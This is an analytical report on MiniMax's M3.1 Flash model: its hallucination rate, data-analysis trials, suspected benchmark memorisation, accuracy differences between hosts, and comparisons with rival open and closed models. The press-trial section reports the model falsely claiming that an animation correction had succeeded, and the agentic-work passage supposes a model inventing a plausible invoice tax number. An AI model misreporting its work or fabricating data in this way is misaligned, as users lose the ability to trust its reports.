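TMTPost reports that M3.1 Flash answered 56.2% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 92.8%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which also include those it answered partly right or declined. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 56 right. Of the other 44, it would get about 41 wrong and answer 3 partly right or decline them.

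The next table gives the same breakdown for M3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which got almost as many answers right. The counts are rounded, and the last row is the share of wrong answers among those that were clearly right or wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 17 | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong | 15 | 41 | 25 |
| Partly right or declined | 68 | 3 | 20 |
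| Hallucination rate | 18.4% | 92.8% | 55.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 48% | 42% | 31% |

M3 had a low hallucination rate mainly because it declined to answer so often. Artificial Analysis (2026) had pointed this out in June, when it measured a hallucination rate of 16.1% and an accuracy of 15.0%. When M3 did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash gets more questions right than M3 but almost never declines. It compares less well with Gemini, which got nearly as many questions right with 16 fewer wrong answers.

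The rate can also mislead when a model is very accurate. A model that got 95 questions right and 5 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although most people would trust it more than M3. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so readers need to consider it together with accuracy.

Version 5 of the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to 100% minus the hallucination rate. With the October figures, M3.1 Flash would get 5.6 points for accuracy and 0.4 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 6.0, while M3 would get 1.7 and 4.1, a total of 5.8. Version 5 uses revised questions, so the real contributions will differ somewhat, but most of M3.1 Flash's 10-point lead over M3 probably comes from the other eight tests.

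A confident answer from M3.1 Flash to a factual question is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Asked when an obscure regional law took effect, M3 would often decline to answer, whereas M3.1 Flash would usually give a date. The test questions are hard, so the model will probably make fewer mistakes on everyday facts. For reference work, though, it needs a search tool or the relevant documents, and users need to check its answers against them.

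In agentic work, the harm from a wrong guess depends on whether anything checks it. If the model invents a function name, the program fails when the agent runs it, and the model can look up the right name. If an invoice has no tax number and the model fills in a plausible one, nothing fails, and the error may reach the customer.

### Data analysis and hands-on trials

Another test covered this second kind of mistake, and M3.1 Flash did well. Researchers from Plotly, which makes software for charts and data analysis, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, gave models a simulated 20-million-row database of a wind power business. The models had to run their own queries to answer business questions. Some were trap questions that the data couldn't answer, such as how much solar power the company had generated.

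M3.1 Flash passed 41 of the 43 questions, according to TMTPost, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it failed at most two of the traps. The contrast with AA-Omniscience makes sense because here the model could check the database and see that it contained no solar data. In AA-Omniscience it can rely only on its memory, and it seems to be a poor judge of what it remembers.

Space Bunny, the early version, had passed 38 of the same questions in September, a difference of three that could be chance. The researchers had also hidden five patterns in the data to see whether the models would find them without being asked. M3.1 Flash found all five, while Space Bunny found two. M3.1 Flash was slower, taking a median of 3 minutes per question compared with 36 seconds for Space Bunny.

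The press trials were much smaller. In the campus test described in the section on costs, 雷峰网 checked the two exported 3D models and found all six building numbers in both. It preferred M3.1 Flash's page for its interactive details, such as the orange outline that appeared around a building when clicked. DeepSeek's page gave more room to the building data.

TMTPost had M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model each make a four-second animation of an armoured cat facing a dragon, based on two reference pictures. DeepSeek's animation matched the pictures but hardly moved, and it ran for about 6.2 seconds. M3.1 Flash's was the right length and had more movement, but neither animal matched its picture. TMTPost reports that when the testers asked for a correction, MiniMax's product replied that it had kept the bow, armour and cape, but the cat's face and clothes still didn't match. This is a single case,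 but it resembles the false reports of success that Zapier found in other models on AutomationBench.

### Did the model memorise test questions?

The suspicion began with a Chinese blogger called 猫老板, who runs a private benchmark of logic, mathematics and programming problems. Tasks include finding clues in server logs and working out the rules of an unexplained game. The blogger adds new problems every month and keeps some old ones for comparison. Each model gets three attempts at a problem, and only the best one counts. A right answer with faulty reasoning earns no points.

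M3.1 Flash scored close to full marks on the old problems and close to zero on the new ones. It used over 40,000 tokens per problem on average, but solved some of the hard ones with about 10,000. The gap in scores and the short solutions are both consistent with memorisation, since recalling an answer takes less reasoning than working it out. TMTPost doesn't give other models' results, which would help show whether the new problems were simply harder.

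A second blogger, Binkg, changed the wording of a public AA-Omniscience question. The original question was which long-range planning method forecasts the number, location and size of new factories, and the answer is resource requirements planning (RRP). Binkg changed "long-range" to "medium-range" and replaced the factories with the workers, equipment and capacity needed to meet a production schedule, which makes the right answer rough-cut capacity planning (RCCP). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Gemini 4 Argon changed their answers to RCCP, but M3.1 Flash still answered RRP.

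TMTPost repeated the test in English and got the same wrong answer from M3.1 Flash, but the model answered correctly when asked in Chinese in a new conversation. The model may have memorised the English question. It may also have confused two closely related terms, and models often give different answers when asked the same question again. One altered question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

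Binkg also found the improvement in accuracy suspicious. M3.1 Flash scored 39.5 points higher than M3 on AA-Omniscience, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had gained only 3.4 points over Kimi K3. But Binkg's comparison leaves out how often M3 declined to answer. M3 was right on about 52% of the questions that it clearly got right or wrong. If it had answered every question with the same accuracy, it would have scored about 52%, only 4 points below M3.1 Flash. It would probably have done worse, since models tend to decline the questions they are least sure of. Even so, guessing more often could account for a large part of M3.1 Flash's gain.

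Binkg suspected that MiniMax had collected the questions when Artificial Analysis tested M3 through MiniMax's servers in June. That is technically possible even when a test is kept private. But the requests contain only the questions, so MiniMax would have had to find the answers itself. No request logs or training records support the accusation.

Even if all 39.5 points came from memorised questions and the same gain carried over to version 5, removing it would lower M3.1 Flash's index score by only about 4 points, leaving the model about 6 points ahead of M3.

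For a convincing test, researchers would alter a few hundred questions, ask each version many times, and compare how much accuracy each model loses. Because MiniMax released the weights, they can do this on their own machines without sending the questions to the company, as TMTPost points out. A large loss of accuracy would show that the model relies on memorised questions, but researchers could not tell how those questions got into the training data, which remain private.

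### Why the choice of host matters

A good score on one company's servers doesn't guarantee the same quality on another's, even when both run the same open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 services hosting six other open models with copies that Artificial Analysis had set up according to the developers' instructions. Of these services, 24 did statistically worse than the Artificial Analysis copy. With 95% confidence intervals, only two or three would have been flagged by chance if none had a real fault.

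The comparison uses 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 difficult science questions and 25 questions about texts of around 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis divides a service's score on each test by the score of Artificial Analysis's own copy of the model, then averages the three ratios. For example, one service for GLM-5.3 Flash scored 22.3% on the science questions and Artificial Analysis's copy scored 55.4%, a ratio of 40%. If the service had matched the copy on the other two tests, its overall result would have been (40 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 80.

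That service limited each answer to about 32,000 tokens, and roughly half of its answers to the science questions reached the limit before the model had finished reasoning. Other services cut off long requests after a fixed time or, with no apparent cause, produced about 30% less reasoning than the original.

Two services for Muse Spark Open damaged its tool calls by converting text such as booking IDs to numbers, which lowered their tool-calling scores from 59.1% to about 50%. An agent looking up booking "00417", for example, would ask for booking 417 and might find nothing.

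The November edition's six models didn't include M3.1 Flash, but a limit on answer length would be a particular risk for it. It averaged over 40,000 tokens per problem in 猫老板's test, so a host with a 32,000-token limit would have cut off many of those answers.

Low precision looks like a smaller risk. All three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights matched the 8-bit original within the margin of error, and most of M3.1 Flash is already in 4 bits. Hosts can avoid the other faults, since all 22 services for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 were in line with Artificial Analysis's copy. Before moving M3.1 Flash to a cheaper host, a developer can run the same few dozen tasks there and on MiniMax's service, including some that need very long answers and many tool calls.

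## How it compares with other open-weight models and with MiniMax M4

M3.1 Flash was close to the best downloadable models in autumn 2026. It scores 29 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis introduced that version on 27 October, the highest score among models with released weights was 32, reached by both GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. MiniMax's M4, launched on 3 December, scores 47, but the company hasn't released its weights yet.

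Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists M3 at 44 on version 4.1, but M3 scored 29 on version 4.3 and 19 on version 5.

The December scores come from version 5.0.2, which replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so a 10-point change in a model's result on it moves the index by 1 point. M3 stayed at 19 after the change, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each gained a point. M4's 18-point lead over M3.1 Flash is therefore probably accurate to within a point or two.

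| Model | Weights | Version 5, October–November | Version 5.0.2, December | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 | – | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 55 | – | $1.27 |
| MiniMax M4 | Promised | – | 47 | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised by 4 November | 46 | 47 | $3.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Released | 32 | – | – |
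| GLM-5.3 | Released | 32 | – | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Released | 29 | – | $0.49 |
| MiniMax M3 | Released | 19 | 19 | $1.29 |

The December scores are from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) and, for Opus 5.5, 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026).

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek was ahead of MiniMax on price and quality before either company released its current Flash model. Willison noted that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, released in the summer, ranked above M3 on an earlier version of the index. The DeepSeek model scored about 50 and cost roughly $0.03 per task, about a tenth of what M3 cost.

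DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September with a new design and updated its weights on 17 October. The table compares the current version with M3.1 Flash and M4. The DeepSeek specifications come from vLLM's guide.

| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 428 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of lookup memory | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | 23 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 66 billion |
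| Layers | 60 | 40 | 68 |
| Context (tokens) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text, images | Text, images, video |
| Price per million tokens: input / output / cached | $0.15 / $0.60 / $0.015 | $0.15 / $0.60 / $0.003 off-peak | $0.80 / $3.10 / $0.05 |
| Download | 250 GB | 511 GB | – |

M3.1 Flash runs every prompt token through all 60 layers, because each layer needs its own keys and values for that token. DeepSeek split its model's 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. The decoder gets its keys and values for distant text from the encoder's final output, so the model can process a prompt with the encoder alone and use the decoder only when generating text.

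This makes the model cheap to run for agents, which read far more than they write. The 20-call task from the section on costs has 200,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At two operations per active parameter, and leaving out attention, DeepSeek's model needs

$$2 \times (200{,}000 \times 8 \text{ billion} + 50{,}000 \times 16 \text{ billion}) = 4.8 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. M3.1 Flash needs 11.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 2.4 times as many.

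The attention designs also differ. In DeepSeek's model, every layer reads the most recent 128 tokens. To reach further back, an indexer picks 2,048 blocks of 8 stored entries, where each entry stands for one or two tokens. It then scores those 16,384 entries one by one and keeps the best 512. In the earlier example of 40 function calls in 40 different blocks, 512 entries are enough to include every call. A single MSA group in one layer can't include them all, although its blocks contain more text in total. The two companies also trained their models differently, so the models' index scores don't show which kind of attention works better.

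Only four of DeepSeek's layers store compressed keys and values for distant text, and the other layers read from those four. By DeepSeek's count, the cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 34,560 for M3.1 Flash. A 1-million-token conversation therefore needs less than 1 gigabyte of cache instead of about 35. DeepSeek says the smaller cache lowers the cost of serving agents, which helps explain why it can charge a fifth of MiniMax's price for cached input.

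The lookup memory, which DeepSeek calls Engram, has two tables of about 384 million rows each. The model converts the last two, three and four tokens into row numbers, fetches those rows and mixes them into its calculations. After "New York Stock", for example, it might fetch numbers it learned from text about the stock exchange. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so a server can keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips.

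These differences make M3.1 Flash easier than DeepSeek's model to run for one person, but harder to run for many. DeepSeek's download is twice as large, but each 256K-token conversation adds only 0.2 gigabytes of cache, compared with 9.1 for M3.1 Flash. The two models need the same memory at about 30 such conversations. If the server moves the lookup tables off its AI chips, DeepSeek's model needs less chip memory than M3.1 Flash from about 8 conversations onwards.

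DeepSeek also lets users turn reasoning off, which M3.1 Flash doesn't allow. Users can otherwise set DeepSeek's reasoning effort to any whole number from 1 to 100. According to vLLM, DeepSeek's technical report found that efforts of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of maximum effort while using less than half the tokens.

M3.1 Flash is a more natural choice than DeepSeek for video. DeepSeek uses at most 1,024 tokens per still image, while M3 could use up to 5,184. If M3.1 Flash kept M3's image encoder, it can take in more detail from a dense scanned page than DeepSeek can, but the page will cost more to process.

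The independent evidence favours DeepSeek for software development. It scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest of any model with released weights. An attempt counts only if the project's maintainers would accept the change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) explains that this depends on more than whether the code runs. A working fix could fail because it also changes unrelated files or ignores the project's style. MiniMax's own table also shows DeepSeek ahead of M3.1 Flash on DeepSWE.

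The evidence for M3.1 Flash is strongest in office workflows and computer use, but most of it comes from MiniMax's own figures. 财经网's press release describes the two models as complementary, with M3.1 Flash better at business workflows and security. M3.1 Flash's small lead over DeepSeek on AutomationBench could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the leader on the private version of that test in late October, with 78%.

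M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek's model are nearly equal on academic questions. M3.1 Flash scored 43.4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and DeepSeek reports that its October update raised its own score from 36.8 to 42.6. The same update raised DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 31.2 to 42.3, so M3.1 Flash would have looked much stronger in a comparison with the September version.

### GLM and Kimi

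Zhipu's models are larger and more expensive than M3.1 Flash. GLM-5.2, released in June, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. It cost $1.40 per million input tokens, $4.40 per million output tokens and $0.26 per million cached tokens. At those prices, the 20-call task costs 97 cents, 11 times as much as on M3.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 also generated 43,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 24,000 for M3.

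Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is only 3 points ahead of M3.1 Flash on the index. If Zhipu kept similar prices, most customers would need a specific reason to choose GLM-5.3, such as better results on their own tasks. By December Zhipu had GLM-5.4, which scores 28% on FrontierCode, according to IT之家. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scores 26%.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is more capable than M3.1 Flash. In October it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, open or closed, that Artificial Analysis had tested on it. It also scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scored 13% and most other open-weight models scored below 10%. An average index task costs $3.68 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, more than seven times as much as on M3.1 Flash. A company that pays for thousands of routine tasks a day would probably use Kimi only for those that M3.1 Flash fails.

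Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in October, although its weights weren't available. 杨 reports that Moonshot had promised to release them by 4 November.

### Active parameters and scarce compute

M3.1 Flash uses half as many active parameters as M1 and more than twice as many as M2.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
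| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 10.1% |
| M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% |
| M3.1 Flash | October 2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

One explanation for the small active counts of many Chinese models is that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips. The compute needed for pre-training is roughly

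$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how training should change it. M2's 29.2 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by this formula. With M1's active count, the same training would have taken 4.7 times as many.

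A lab short of chips could therefore build a model with few active parameters and use some of the compute it saves for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would also take less compute, because the model needs less to generate each token.

DeepSeek's recent history fits this account. V4.1 Flash has at most 16 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek credits its results partly to larger-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek judged V4.1 Flash good enough to take over requests for V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. MiniMax likewise improved M2 three times through further training without changing its size.

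There is also direct evidence that chips are scarce. The Decoder reported that Chinese laboratories acknowledge their American rivals' lead, and named the chip shortage as one handicap. MiniMax writes of "persistent compute constraints" in its M4 announcement. It used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and says reinforcement learning and evaluation together take up 30% to 40% of its research and development compute.

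But M4 is also the best counterexample to a general move towards very small active parameter counts. Under those constraints, MiniMax built a model with 66 billion active parameters, more than any of its earlier models in the table. It argued that larger models can solve harder problems, and saved compute by using more efficient attention and several kinds of chips. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, doesn't fit that trend either.

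Low active counts would be attractive even with plenty of chips, because they make a model cheaper to serve, and price is one of the main ways these companies compete. It is also hard to tell whether Chinese laboratories use fewer active parameters than American ones, since the leading American companies don't publish their models' sizes. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that scarce compute encourages designs that activate a small *share* of the model. M4 has the highest active count in the table but the lowest active share.

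Size alone explains little about quality. M3 and M3.1 Flash have the same parameter counts but are 10 points apart on the index. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scores higher than both with fewer active parameters.

### MiniMax M4

TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) describes M4 as a multimodal flagship. M4 has more than six times as many total parameters as M3.1 Flash and nearly three times as many active parameters.

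In October, MiniMax promised a "Pro" model that would put capability first. M4 fits that description, but the launch reports by 刘 and IT之家 don't connect the two. A Pro version of M3.1 would presumably also share its generation number, whereas M4 has a new size and a new attention design. MiniMax may still release a separate Pro, or M4 may have taken its place.

In the new attention method, MSA2, all query heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, instead of four as in M3.1 Flash. This could by itself explain why MiniMax reports a cache four times smaller per token. MSA2 also selects smaller blocks, which should help when relevant passages are scattered across a long text. MiniMax reports 4.48 times the previous version's throughput in prefill and 8 times in decode.

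MSA2 also predicts which blocks a layer will need, so MiniMax can keep most of the cache on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than the memory on AI chips but much slower. While the chip works on one layer, the system fetches the blocks for a later one, and the chip doesn't have to wait if the prediction is early enough.

MiniMax designed M4 partly for Chinese chips with less memory. It reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300 when each user gets 100 tokens per second. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory and 13% of its computing power. But the comparison uses different models as well as different chips, so it doesn't show that the Huawei chip is faster.

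M4 scores 47 points on the index, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and costs less than half as much per task. It scores higher than Kimi on FrontierCode (33% to 25%) but lower on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (56% to 68%). M4 also scores 43% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where M3 scored below 1%.

M4 costs 3.6 times as much per index task as M3.1 Flash. In the 20-call example, where both models use the same number of tokens, M4 costs 40.5 cents and M3.1 Flash costs 8.7 cents. Their speeds are almost the same, with Artificial Analysis measuring 16.9 minutes per task for M4 and 17.1 minutes for M3.1 Flash.

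The first hands-on reviews found M4 best at visual work. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) praised its 3D scenes and browser games but found its human faces crude. The reviewer also had M4 edit photos in Lightroom, which it could operate only by looking at the screen. M4 applied the settings in batches and finished in 16 minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had taken 40 minutes for the same number of photos because it edited them one at a time. 快科技 considered M4 weaker at back-end programming.

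Artificial Analysis lists M4 as proprietary because people can't download it yet. MiniMax plans to release the weights after its own and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TrustList, a software directory. At launch, MiniMax gave no release date or licence. It also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and reserved a separate Cyber edition for approved research institutions. MiniMax was less cautious with M3.1 Flash, whose launch post promoted the model's ability to reproduce security flaws.

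Even with open weights, few people could run M4 themselves. At M3.1 Flash's average of 4.7 bits per parameter, M4 would need about 1.6 terabytes of memory, more than the four B300 chips in vLLM's memory test can hold. M3.1 Flash would still be more practical for a small company with its own server.

### The distance to closed models

In December the best models with released or promised weights, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap to the strongest closed models may now be larger, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and GLM-5.3, the best downloadable models in October, were 26 points behind Opus 5.5, and M3.1 Flash was 29 behind. All three scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Anthropic.

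On version 4.3 of the index, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. The gap grew to 12 points when Artificial Analysis changed the tests for version 5, so the increase doesn't mean that open models got worse. The gap may have grown because version 5 has a larger share of private questions. If so, that would suggest that open models had benefited more than closed ones from public tests.

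The individual results don't support this as the main reason. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and 34% on them, while Opus 5.5 scored 68% and 59%. The two tests have weights of 10% and 15%, so they account for about 7 of the 12 points between the models. Open models seem to be furthest behind on difficult academic questions and scientific research, and version 5 gives more weight to both. Kimi beat every closed model on command-line tasks.

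Opus 5.5 scores higher than M3.1 Flash, but at maximum effort it costs about 20 times as much per task. At lower effort, Opus 5.5 scores 35, 6 points more than M3.1 Flash, and costs $0.98 per task, twice as much.

M4 faces stronger competition at its price. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task, a higher score and a lower cost than M4's on nearly the same tests. Customers who are happy to use a model through its developer's servers would need another reason to choose M4, such as its strength in 3D design. GPT-6.1 Sol isn't an option for those who want to run or retrain a model themselves.
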